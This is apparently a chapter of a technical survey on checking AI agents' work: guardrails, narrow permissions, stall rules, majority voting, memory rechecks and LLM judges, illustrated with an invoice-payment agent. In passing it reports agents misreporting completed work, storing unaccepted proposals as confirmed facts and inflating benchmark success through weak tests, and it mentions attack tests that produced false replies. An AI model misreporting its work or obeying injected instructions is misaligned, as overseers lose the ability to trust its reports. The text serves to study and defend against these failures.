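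The test used eleven agent models and measured how often an agent completed the same task in all three attempts. All eight agents tested on the telephone company's tasks improved, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. A check that kept agents from giving up too early may explain much of this gain, which disappeared when a different model played the customer. On the airline tasks, which are more like payments, four of six agents improved and two got worse, with changes from −4 to +10 points.

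A smaller airline test with GPT-4.1 measured the parts of the gate separately. The agent solved 50% of tasks without the gate, 57% with only the model's questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. Returning every proposed change once without checking it left the result at 50%. This suggests that ordinary code provided most of the benefit, although each figure comes from a single pass over 50 tasks. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, returning proposed changes unchecked helped as much as the full gate.

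The researchers also labelled 260 proposed airline changes as correct or incorrect. Kev-27B's answers flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect changes (a 32% detection rate) and 2 of the 159 correct ones (a 1.3% false alarm rate). With 40 invoices a week, the company prepares about 2,080 payments a year. If one in 200 were wrong and these rates carried over, the model would flag about 3 of the 10 wrong payments and 26 of the correct ones. Most flags would be false alarms, despite the low false alarm rate, because so few payments would be wrong.

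The model cost about 0.17 cents per task on the airline tasks, while the commercial models tried in its place cost between 1.3 and 2.3 cents. But repeated attempts also raise the cost of running the agent. On the telephone tasks, GPT-4.1 processed 28% more text with the gate than without it.

A guardrail that judges each action separately can miss a danger that develops over several. For example, an agent might find an internal file, copy it to a shared folder and later make the folder public. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to track the whole run. At each step, it updates a fixed-size summary of the run, which is much faster than rereading the transcript. Before each action, it produces one score for immediate harm and another for the risk building up over the run. It smooths the second score in two ways, with a running average and with an average over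 the latest steps.

DreamGuard combines the resulting three numbers with a rule known as noisy-or:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

Each p is a risk score and each w is its weight. If every weight is 1 and every score is 0.3, S is about 0.66, so several weak signals can together trigger a hold even if none would alone. A high score for immediate harm blocks the action outright.

To set the threshold for a hold, the researchers recorded the highest value of S that each of a set of safe runs reached. With 99 safe runs and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th lowest of the 99 peaks. A new safe run would then have about a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided it resembled the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues set their thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and kept them for three others:

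| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

For the invoice company, a false alarm rate of 3.7% per run would interrupt about two Monday runs a year, and a rate of 29.4% would interrupt about 15. The SafetyDrift results are also less certain than they look, because the detection and false alarm rates for DreamGuard and its competitors are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a small test set. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness. Each check took about 25 milliseconds. The benchmarks cover dangers such as data leaks, stolen credentials and malicious instructions, so they provide little evidence about whether DreamGuard would notice a wrong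 amount.

### Which actions reach a guardrail

A guardrail can check only the requests that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which ones a control would check from different positions in the system. A basic gateway between the harness and its remote tools checks one path, and the harness's own permission system checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it receives only low-level information such as file names and network addresses. For example, it could detect that the agent contacted the accounting system but could not read the payment amount.

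Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage by running the same 15 actions under each arrangement and comparing the control's own log with an independent record from the kernel. They replayed the actions from a script so that no language model could vary them. A gateway combined with the harness's permission system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. A kernel-level control checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. On these figures, the two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

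The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. An action counted as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control then made the wrong decision.

How much this matters for the invoice company depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can run any program has many ways to act that a payment guardrail would never check, far more than one that can only read the mailbox, search the supplier list and create payment drafts. General commands are difficult to judge even when they reach the guardrail. In one set of tests, LEANGUARD blocked 2,728 of them because it could not determine what they would do.

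### Why a wrong amount can break no rule

Suppose the agent misreads Harlow Print's invoice and drafts a payment of €1,480 instead of €1,840. The supplier is on the list, the account is correct, the amount is below €10,000 and the invoice hasn't been paid before. The guardrail allows the draft because the company permits payments of €1,480 to Harlow Print.

A forbidden action breaks a rule that the company could have written before the invoice arrived. A mistaken action may be acceptable in general and wrong only for this particular invoice. Some small mistakes break a general rule as well, and a guardrail can stop those:

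| Error | Can a rule stop it? | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing invoice number | Yes | The request |
| Payment above the limit | Yes | The request |
| Second payment for the same invoice number | Yes | A record of earlier payments |
| Account belongs to a different supplier from the one named | Yes | The current supplier list |
| Wrong supplier, with that supplier's own account | Only with outside evidence | Independent confirmation of who sent the invoice |
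| €1,480 instead of €1,840 | Only with outside evidence | The amount from a source other than the agent |
| Cost assigned to the wrong department | Often not | Knowledge of what the purchase was for |
| Invoice overlooked | Not by checking requests | A list of the invoices that need payment |

In the labelled airline changes from *Think Before You Act*, 42 of the 101 incorrect changes failed none of the questions that the system had derived from the policy. The paper attributes this to the questions describing the company's rules and not what the customer wanted. Answering every question correctly would therefore have exposed at most 58% of the incorrect changes. Kev-27B flagged 32, so it missed at least 27 of the 59 that did fail a question. These results come from one airline benchmark, and the share of errors that such questions can catch could be quite different for invoices.

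The company could add a rule that the payment must equal the invoice total. This works if the total comes from a purchase order or a machine-readable invoice. But if the agent read the total from the document itself, the rule only compares the agent's figure of €1,480 with itself, so the payment passes. The same problem arises when the agent chooses between Harlow Print and Harlow Printing Supplies. A rule can catch a draft that combines one firm's name with the other's account, but if the agent chooses the wrong firm and uses that firm's account, every field matches the supplier list.

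A rule about unusual amounts would catch some of these errors. Suppose Harlow Print's invoices usually come to about €1,800, and the guardrail holds any payment that differs from that by more than 20%. The mistaken €1,480 is about 18% lower and passes. A limit of 10% would catch it, but would also hold correct payments whenever the company ordered a little more or less printing than usual.

When an agent overlooks an invoice, it makes no request for the guardrail to examine. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses such omissions by turning a policy into a map of required steps, tracking the unfinished ones and directing the agent to them. In its tests, the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts rose by an average of 20 percentage points. But it is difficult to decide which steps remain. JevAct includes a similar check for agents that are about to give up on a customer and hand them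 off. In offline tests on the airline tasks, the check flagged 26% of these hand-offs in attempts that had otherwise succeeded, so the researchers switched it off for those tasks.

A guardrail on tool calls also leaves the agent's written reports unchecked. When Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD against deliberate attacks, 289 succeeded, but none of them changed any records. The harm was in the agent's replies, which included misstated bills and false claims about company policy. An invoice agent could likewise report that it had matched all 40 invoices when it had matched only 38, and the accountant might then approve the batch without looking for the other two.

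### Limiting the damage with narrow permissions

Since some mistakes will pass, a company can also limit the damage from any one of them by giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. In LEANGUARD's attack tests, a permission specifies who may act, on which record, with which operation, up to what amount and during what period. The invoice company could allow its agent to create payment drafts but not release them, with a limit of €3,000 per draft and €15,000 per week. If the agent read €1,840 as €18,400, the limit would stop the draft even if nobody noticed the misreading. The €1,480 draft would still go through, but the damage would be an underpayment of €360.

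Narrow permissions can also prevent useful work. Sankar and colleagues tested an extreme case in which agents could read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half the lost tasks were medical cases in which the system refused to register the patient, so nothing else could proceed.

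The effect on ordinary tasks depended on the type of work. At the telephone company, where these tasks rarely required a change, agents still completed 75% of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In finance, completion of ordinary tasks dropped from 86.7% to zero. The invoice agent resembles the finance agents because its task is to create something, so the company has to give it some write access and decide the minimum it needs.

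Permissions checked one request at a time also fail to stop errors that depend on earlier steps. Sankar and colleagues compared guardrails on the τ²-bench tasks, including Progent, which grants agents minimal permissions. Violations took effect in 2.6% of attempts with Progent and 2.0% with no guardrail, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents completed 66.9% of their tasks with Progent and 72.7% with no guardrail. Most of the remaining violations involved acting in the wrong order, such as changing a telephone line before identifying the customer, or acting on a record in the wrong state. The comparison favoured LEANGUARD because it used LEANGUARD's own rules to define a violation.

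The limit also applies separately to each run. With a cap of €15,000 a week, an error that goes unnoticed for four weeks could in principle cost €60,000. A more likely error is a false note that sends Harlow Print's €1,840 to the wrong firm every Monday, which would total €7,360 over the same period. A lower cap reduces the most the company can lose in a week, but how long the losses continue depends on how soon someone compares the payments with the invoices.

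## How do continuous checks work, and how often must they run?

The guardrail let the €1,480 draft through because it broke no rule. A check could still catch it by opening Harlow Print's invoice again, reading the total and comparing it with the draft. Checks like this can run after a step, at the end of a run or between runs. Which mistakes they find depends mainly on what they read:

| Kind of check | What it reads | Example in the invoice run | A mistake it misses |
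|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the output | The finished result | The drafts add up to the total in the agent's summary | An amount that is wrong in both places |
| Fresh look at the environment | The mailbox and accounting system as they now stand | There are 40 invoice emails and 40 drafts | A draft for the wrong supplier |
| Comparison with the request | The original instruction and the result | The run covered the whole past week | An error in something the instruction left open |
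| Agreement among attempts | Several answers to the same question | Three separate readings of an invoice all give €1,840 | A misreading that all three share |
| Stall rule | The pattern of recent steps | The agent has repeated the same search three times | A run that goes smoothly in the wrong direction |

Checks that a program can run usually give the strongest evidence. *AgentBetta* (2026), a design for a small agent, uses these checks first and uses a separate evaluator only where no such check exists. The verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. An unattended task needs the indeterminate verdict for cases such as the accounting system going offline. A check limited to pass and fail would then have to mark a draft it had not read as right or wrong.

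Programmed checks also take little computation. In the pilot study of *VReAct* (2026), which adds a layer of checks to a conventional agent, ordinary code made eight of the nine corrections without calling a model, though nine is too few to establish a rate. The code mainly made the agent stop for a stated reason. In the invoice run, the accountant would then at least know why a batch was incomplete.

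Passing a test proves little if the test is weak. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, came from weak tests or leaked training data. A check that inspects the current state of the environment is often harder to pass by accident. Osmani quotes an instruction from the Claude Code team that forbids the agent from reporting a change to a web page as complete just because the edit succeeded. The agent has to open the page in a browser, click the new button, compare before-and-after screenshots, and look for new error messages. The invoice agent could likewise read each draft back from the accounting system instead of relying on the reply it got when it created the draft.

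Osmani also has a second agent verify the first one's work, since the evaluator behind Claude Code's /goal command reads only the transcript. In one of his examples, an agent accepts a page's speed on a desktop computer, but the user cares about phones. Measuring the desktop speed again would only confirm the result, so the second agent has to check the work against what the user wanted to find the mistake.

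Stall rules require no understanding of the task. Osmani would stop a loop when the agent gives the same command a third time and nothing has changed since the second. One of his prompts ends the run after two turns without improvement or ten turns in total. Two engineers writing for VentureBeat describe an agent that could not resolve a scheduling conflict and sent 300 calendar invitations in an hour. A limit on retries would have passed the problem to a person after the fifth attempt.

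Agents seldom run such checks unprompted. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted how often seven models checked their work after an edit in terminal tasks. Depending on the model, they ran a recognizable checking command in a later turn, before the next edit, in only 6% to 14% of cases. When the harness sent a reminder after an edit, a check followed within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. Reminders help, but a harness that runs the check itself doesn't rely on the agent to act on them.

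Models often recheck their own reasoning. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), these rechecks use extra compute but rarely change an intermediate result. Chen and colleagues also conclude that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without evidence from outside the model. When the agent rereads "€1,480" in its own notes, it learns nothing new about the invoice.

### A million steps without a mistake

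Asking the same question several times can remove errors that occur at random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

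The researchers used a fresh model call for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The context stayed short because no call saw the long history of earlier moves. For each move, the harness collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

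The chance that the correct answer wins follows from a symmetry. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct and, as the worst case, suppose that all wrong answers agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. Exchanging right and wrong votes produces a mirror sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, the chance of a correct decision is

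P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is P(step) raised to the power s.

With 99% accuracy per answer, the odds in favour of a correct decision are 99ᵏ to 1:

| Lead required | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| k = 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| k = 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

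Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 takes about a third more model calls and increases the chance of a perfect run from a third to 99%. For a fixed chance of a perfect run, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the accuracy of several models on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers, because they expected it to have the lowest total cost among the commercial models they considered. Its error rate was around one in 1,000 for answers of normal length, so a lead of three was enough. The full run made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Earlier attempts at the puzzle had got no further than roughly a few hundred steps.

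The task suits the method unusually well. Each step has exactly one correct answer, so a program can count identical answers as votes. The steps are about equally difficult, and the error rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks. The prompt also contained a plan, so the model didn't have to devise one. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without any model, but they wanted to measure how reliably a model can carry out instructions.

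The position of the disks also contains everything the next call needs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that over a million steps, the rate of wrong votes and the chance of losing something essential at each handoff must both be about one in a million or less. If the chance of loss at each handoff were one in 100,000, the whole run would succeed less than 0.005% of the time, however good the votes were. An agent that passes on a summary of its work instead of the complete state could hardly meet that standard.

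Reading the total on a clear invoice comes close to these conditions, but choosing between Harlow Print and Harlow Printing Supplies doesn't if the choice depends on something the accountant said on the phone. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which models divide the task themselves and vote on each division. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and reached 95% on six-digit ones. Because each multiplication has a single correct answer, these results are weak evidence about work that requires judgement.

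### When every voter makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate passes never failed on the same move. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would produce. This happened mostly when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds removed some of these shared errors. The error rate rose to roughly 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and kept changing.

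Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model read the list backwards, mistook disk 14 at the bottom of a peg for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of the published wrong answers gave this same move but different resulting positions, so the harness counted them as separate candidates. This split the votes for the wrong move, and the correct answer eventually won.

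If more than half of the answers at a step share a mistake, voting makes the result worse. With p = 0.4 and a single wrong alternative, the correct answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and 16% at k = 4.

Even rare shared failures can make a majority vote much less reliable. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who usually err independently but sometimes enter a state that changes the error rate of all nine at once. If each voter normally errs 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 decisions. If a shared failure also occurs in 1% of decisions and raises each voter's error rate to 90%, the majority is wrong about once in 100 decisions, or 300 times as often. Each voter's overall error rate rises only from 5% to about 5.9%, so measuring the voters one at a time would barely reveal the problem.

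Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky phrasing cannot skew every vote. Using different models may also help, since they may make different mistakes. Neither remedy helps if the scan of Harlow Print's invoice is missing a digit, because every vote relies on the same scan.

A checker can examine why answers differ instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows a model the point where several lines of reasoning diverge, with the evidence for each. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the checking model its own workspace and tools for gathering evidence. In its experiments, disagreement often exposed a correct alternative, while consensus could conceal an error. With Gemini 3.5 Flash both doing and checking the work, the system scored 6.7 points higher than a single attempt on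 one office-work benchmark and 8.9 points higher on another. But repeating whole tasks is expensive. The project's approximately 26,000 attempts cost more than $100,000, or roughly $4 each.

### Why stored records need rechecking

A vote can catch an error in a new answer, but not one that entered a supplier note last month. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent maintains a large set of records and each run corrupts 0.5% of those that are still correct. After 100 runs, which take a weekly task just under two years, about 39% of the records are wrong (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

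One possible check examines only the changes in the latest run and catches 70% of new errors. Another looks at all the records after every run but finds and repairs only 10% of the errors present, old or new. The table shows the share of wrong records under each:

| Check after every run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| Catches 70% of new errors | 1.5% | 7.2% | 14% |
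| Repairs 10% of all errors present | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| The same, but blind to one error in five | 3.3% | 8.1% | 12% |

The first check looks better in a short trial, but any error it misses is never corrected. The second can still catch old errors on every run, so an error survives about nine runs on average. If each run corrupts a share c of the correct records and each recheck repairs a share r of the errors, the share of records with errors settles at c(1 − r)/(c + r − cr). With c = 0.005 and r = 0.1, that is 4.3%.

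These figures assume that all sound records face the same risk, that damage doesn't spread from one record to another, and that every repair is correct. The most important assumption is that an error missed this week has the same chance of being found next week. The last row of the table drops this assumption for a fifth of the errors, which no recheck can detect. By run 100, these make up about three quarters of the remaining errors. If rechecks could detect none of the errors, the share of damaged records would be back at 39%.

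The corruption rate is also an assumption. In editing tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lost an average of about 1.7% of the content per edit, more than three times the rate assumed here. Few scheduled tasks involve such drastic edits, however.

Evidence from agents' memories suggests that blind spots are a real danger. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after long conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed facts. Hermes also kept outdated values after 27% to 47% of revisions. In the same way, the invoice agent might suggest treating the two Harlow firms as one, receive no reply and record the suggestion as agreed. A model that rereads this note will probably accept it. *ERRAND* (2026), which presents a method for rechecking memory on a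 limited budget, cites several studies in which models approved too much of their own knowledge when they audited it.

A note can also become wrong without changing. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies notes whose source was later corrected. These notes read the same as those whose source was not corrected, so the agent cannot tell from the text which ones to check. In the experiment, requesting a note's source always returned any correction too, but the agent could make only a limited number of requests. It missed a correction whenever it used them all on other notes.

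With a limited budget, it makes sense to recheck the information that would do the most harm if it were wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that a memory's age and source are not enough to decide whether to recheck it. The same stored delivery address may be good enough for one shipment but need confirmation before another, because a mistake would do more harm in the second case. The invoice company should check Harlow Print's bank account before every payment, but it can check the supplier's preferred email greeting less often.

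Rechecking can also damage sound records. If the second check in the illustration also spoiled 0.5% of the sound records each time, the level would settle near 9% instead of 4%. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a check before storage can discard useful information by rejecting a memory that the evidence supports. More detailed checking creates more opportunities for this mistake. A sound note that has to pass five separate tests, each right 95% of the time, gets through only 77% of the time.

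An agent may also store the results of a faulty check in its memory. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, the system required unanimous approval and counted a technical error in the checking process as a rejection. It then kept the resulting wrong criticisms in memory, where they could influence later attempts. Denying a payment when a check malfunctions is a safe default, but it is not safe to record that denial as evidence of a mistake.

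### How many steps should pass between checks?

Checking after every step wastes effort when most steps are correct, but waiting until the end means repeating more work after an error. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculated the best compromise for a run that can return to the last approved state. Suppose each step fails independently with probability ε and a perfect check costs as much as c steps. Checking a stretch of m steps costs m + c, and the stretch passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Since the agent repeats a rejected stretch until it passes, the expected cost of a run of n steps is

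T = (n/m) × (m + c) / (1 − ε)ᵐ

When errors are rare and checks are not too expensive, the cheapest interval is close to √(c/ε). If checks become four times as expensive, the interval should therefore double. Applied to a 200-step invoice run with a 1% error rate per step and a check that costs as much as four steps, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|
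| 1 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 310 |
| 20 | 293 |
| 40 | 329 |
| 200 | 1,523 |

The exact interval matters little here, since anything from 10 to 40 steps costs at most about 12% more than the best choice. Very short or very long intervals cost several times as much. But the formula applies only to work the agent can redo. An email to a supplier, for example, needs a check before the agent sends it, even if the last check was one step earlier.

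Waiting between checks also makes sense only if each check involves some fixed work, such as loading instructions or logging in to the accounting system. If checking twice as many steps takes twice as much work, waiting saves nothing, and it is best to check every step.

Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. The model made a mistake in about 4.9% of steps, and 51 of 100 unchecked chains ended correctly. When the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the intervals that required the least total work among those tested were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. In a further test on 100 new chains, checking every four steps left one failure. It took the equivalent of 25.2 steps of work per chain, compared with 16 for a chain without checks or repeats.

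A program could check each stretch by combining its known calculations to work out what the result should be, which few office tasks allow. Some numbers were much harder for the model than others, so a pooled error rate did not fit the data, just as a single rate did not fit the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined.

Suppose 5% of an agent's answers are wrong, and a less reliable checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. After one check, 1.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. A second, independent check reduces this to 0.6%. But if the same 30% of wrong answers always pass, the second check removes none of them and rejects more correct answers, so the share of wrong ones rises slightly, to 1.9%. In the experiments, the checking model's errors depended on the answer it was examining, so repeated checks probably help less than they would if they were independent.

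Fast checks can also be combined with slower, more reliable ones. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a 5% error rate, a fast but imperfect check that takes a fifth as much work as a step, and a perfect check that takes as much work as two steps. Running only the perfect check, about every five steps, takes a total of 1.81 steps' worth of work per completed step. Running the fast check after every step and the perfect one after every 51 steps reduces this to 1.41. The invoice company could have a program compare the bank account after every draft and a separate agent reread the invoices once at the end.

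### What changes when checks run more often

Few experiments vary the timing of checks while keeping the checker the same. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared a check every five steps with one only when the agent declared itself finished. It did so with an ordinary checking model and with an improved one that works in two stages to counter its tendency to agree with the agent:

| Checker and timing | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Web tasks (VisualWebArena) |
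|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at the end | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary, every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Improved, at the end | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Improved, every five steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

More frequent checks raised the success rate by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Improving the checker raised it more, especially on the web tasks, where it added about 8 points. A team that can make only one of these changes should probably improve the checker.

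Checking an agent when it seems stuck or reaches a milestone can work better than checking at regular intervals. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared these event-based checks with checks every three, five or seven steps. On OSWorld, the best regular schedule achieved 55.1% success at a cost of $0.07, while the event-based checks achieved 58.2% at $0.05. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the figures were 52.5% at $0.24 and 58.8% at $0.21. WebArena runs average only about ten steps, so a check every five or seven steps can easily come too early or too late. The invoice run has natural milestones, such as when the agent has listed the week's invoices but not yet drafted any payments.

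Some checks can run before the work starts. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) examines agents that run long simulations of wind in cities, where a wrong setting can waste the whole computation. The settings can be checked beforehand, but the data can only be checked as it appears. Checks at set points in the agent's budget found most of the first recorded problems before the task ended, which left time for repairs. Verification took an average of 20.8 seconds per task, mostly for checking files, numbers and published rules. Responding to a problem could take far longer if the simulation had to run again.

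Checks also do not have to delay the agent. *Sherlock* (2025) determines which steps in a workflow are most likely to cause errors and checks only those. Choosing the checks this way cost 26.0% less than a search-based method. The agent continues working while a check runs and returns to the last verified result if the check fails. This reduced execution time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check. The invoice agent could continue reading invoices during a check, but it should not send anything to a supplier until the result arrives.

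People face the same trade-off when they supervise an agent. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that users who found an error usually traced it back through the earlier steps, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. They built a model that places confirmation requests where these activities should take the least time overall. In a test with 48 participants, confirmation during the task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirmation only at the end, and 39 preferred it. In an unattended run, however, such a request may leave the task waiting until someone responds.

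Between runs, a person can inspect a sample of completed work, as the engineers in VentureBeat recommend for errors that nobody would otherwise notice. Suppose a false note sends one of the 40 weekly payments to the wrong firm. If the accountant checked five payments each week, she would have a 12.5% chance of selecting the wrong one and would need eight weeks on average to find it. By then, €14,720 of Harlow Print's money would have gone to the wrong firm. A program that compared all 40 payments with independent records could find the error in the first week.

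## How well do automated checkers find the first mistake?

A program can compare 40 payments with independent records because someone has specified what to compare. Much of an agent's work has no such record, so a language-model judge checks the log of the run instead. Ideally, the judge would identify the first wrong step. Suppose the invoice agent matches an invoice to the wrong Harlow firm at step 62 and drafts the payment at step 65. If the judge identifies step 65 as the first mistake and the agent restarts there, it will draft the same wrong payment because the wrong match is still in place. If the judge reports only that the run failed, someone has to read the log or redo all 200 steps.

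### The TRAVERSE benchmark

Rahman and colleagues turned part of their collection of annotated runs into TRAVERSE, a test of how well a judge finds the first mistake. It has 600 software repairs, 721 terminal tasks and 102 biological analyses, and about 62% of these runs contain a mistake. The judge receives the task description, a definition of an error similar to the annotators', and the numbered steps, each with the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. It must return the number of the first step that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. It does not receive the outcome of the task or a correct solution.

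An answer is exact if it names the same step as the human annotators. The researchers also counted answers within one or three steps of that step. The table shows the results for software runs. Its last column is derived from the paper's figures and doesn't appear in the paper itself.

| Judge | Exact step | Within three steps | Flawed runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 71% | 48% |
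| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 32% | 17% |

GPT-5.5 had the best exact score on terminal runs, at 32.3%. It reached 63.2% on biology runs, but the flawed ones averaged only about 12 steps. Rahman and colleagues conclude that longer runs are harder, and report that within each kind of task the judges were furthest off on the longest runs. But a wrong guess can be further off in a longer run, which weakens that second finding as evidence. Length also can't fully explain the scores, because all six judges located the mistake more often in flawed terminal runs than in flawed software runs, even though the terminal runs were longer on average. The median first mistake came at step 7 in the terminal runs and step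 14 in the software runs, which may have made the terminal mistakes easier to find.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored low on software partly because it rarely flagged any runs. When it did flag a flawed run, it identified the right step about 23% of the time, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Saying only that a run failed

Rahman and colleagues say that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. They measure detection with F1, which combines the share of the judge's alarms that are right with the share of flawed runs it flags. The best F1 was 88.2% on terminal runs and 69.9% on software runs.

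These scores look much less impressive next to those of a judge that flags every run without reading it. About 75% of the terminal runs in TRAVERSE contain a mistake, so this judge would get an F1 of 85.7% on them. On the software runs, 51% of which contain a mistake, it would get 67.5%, higher than five of the six real judges. Most of the apparent difference between terminal and software tasks comes from the different shares of runs with mistakes. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the flawed terminal runs, but also about 80% of the clean ones.

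Tests of how well checkers locate a mistake need a similar baseline. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they studied, because most of these agents had given up and the labels put the mistake at the point where they stopped. On failures where replaying the run could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. It should also do much worse on TRAVERSE, where the first mistakes are spread over many positions.

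Only 66 of the 596 failures Naagarajan and Streif studied had a step that made the goal unreachable. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped. Similarly, if the invoice agent overlooks an email, a judge may find nothing wrong with any step the agent took.

### Small errors in long texts

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges of 1,000 agent runs, most of them shorter than those in TRAVERSE. The agents answered questions, did research on the web, called tools and served simulated customers. The models had to label every step as correct, wrong or neutral. A neutral step is a reasonable attempt that makes no progress, such as opening a web page that turns out to be offline.

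The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps but was right about the first mistake in only 65.8% of runs. That 65.8% includes mistake-free runs that the judge correctly passed, so it isn't comparable with the 32.3% from TRAVERSE. Scores for finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of the runs.

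The two strongest judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail, one commercial and one open, labelled too many steps as correct. When the researchers read the judges' wrong verdicts, they found that models overlooked factual errors and broken rules, especially when these were small or hidden in long texts. They don't report how often this happened. One such error would be €1,480 in place of €1,840 somewhere in a 200-step log. Some judges also rejected correct steps after inventing constraints that the task didn't contain, so telling a judge to be stricter could easily make it reject more correct steps.

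### How Scout learned to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own checker, Scout. It has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the judges above. The human labels recorded which steps were wrong but not why, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write a step-by-step explanation for each run, repeating this until the explanation's verdicts matched the labels. Scout learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 software and terminal runs.

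In the next stage, Scout wrote four analyses of its own for each run. A program scored them against the human labels, and the training made the better ones more likely. For a flawed run the score, or reward, was

r = 0.7 × (R_c × R_i) + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it labelled wrong, and V is 1 if it correctly said that the run contained a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a clean run, Scout earned the first part only by labelling every step correct.

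The multiplication matters because most steps are correct. Take a run of 30 steps, three of them wrong:

| What the checker does | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Labels every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds one mistake, no false alarms | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
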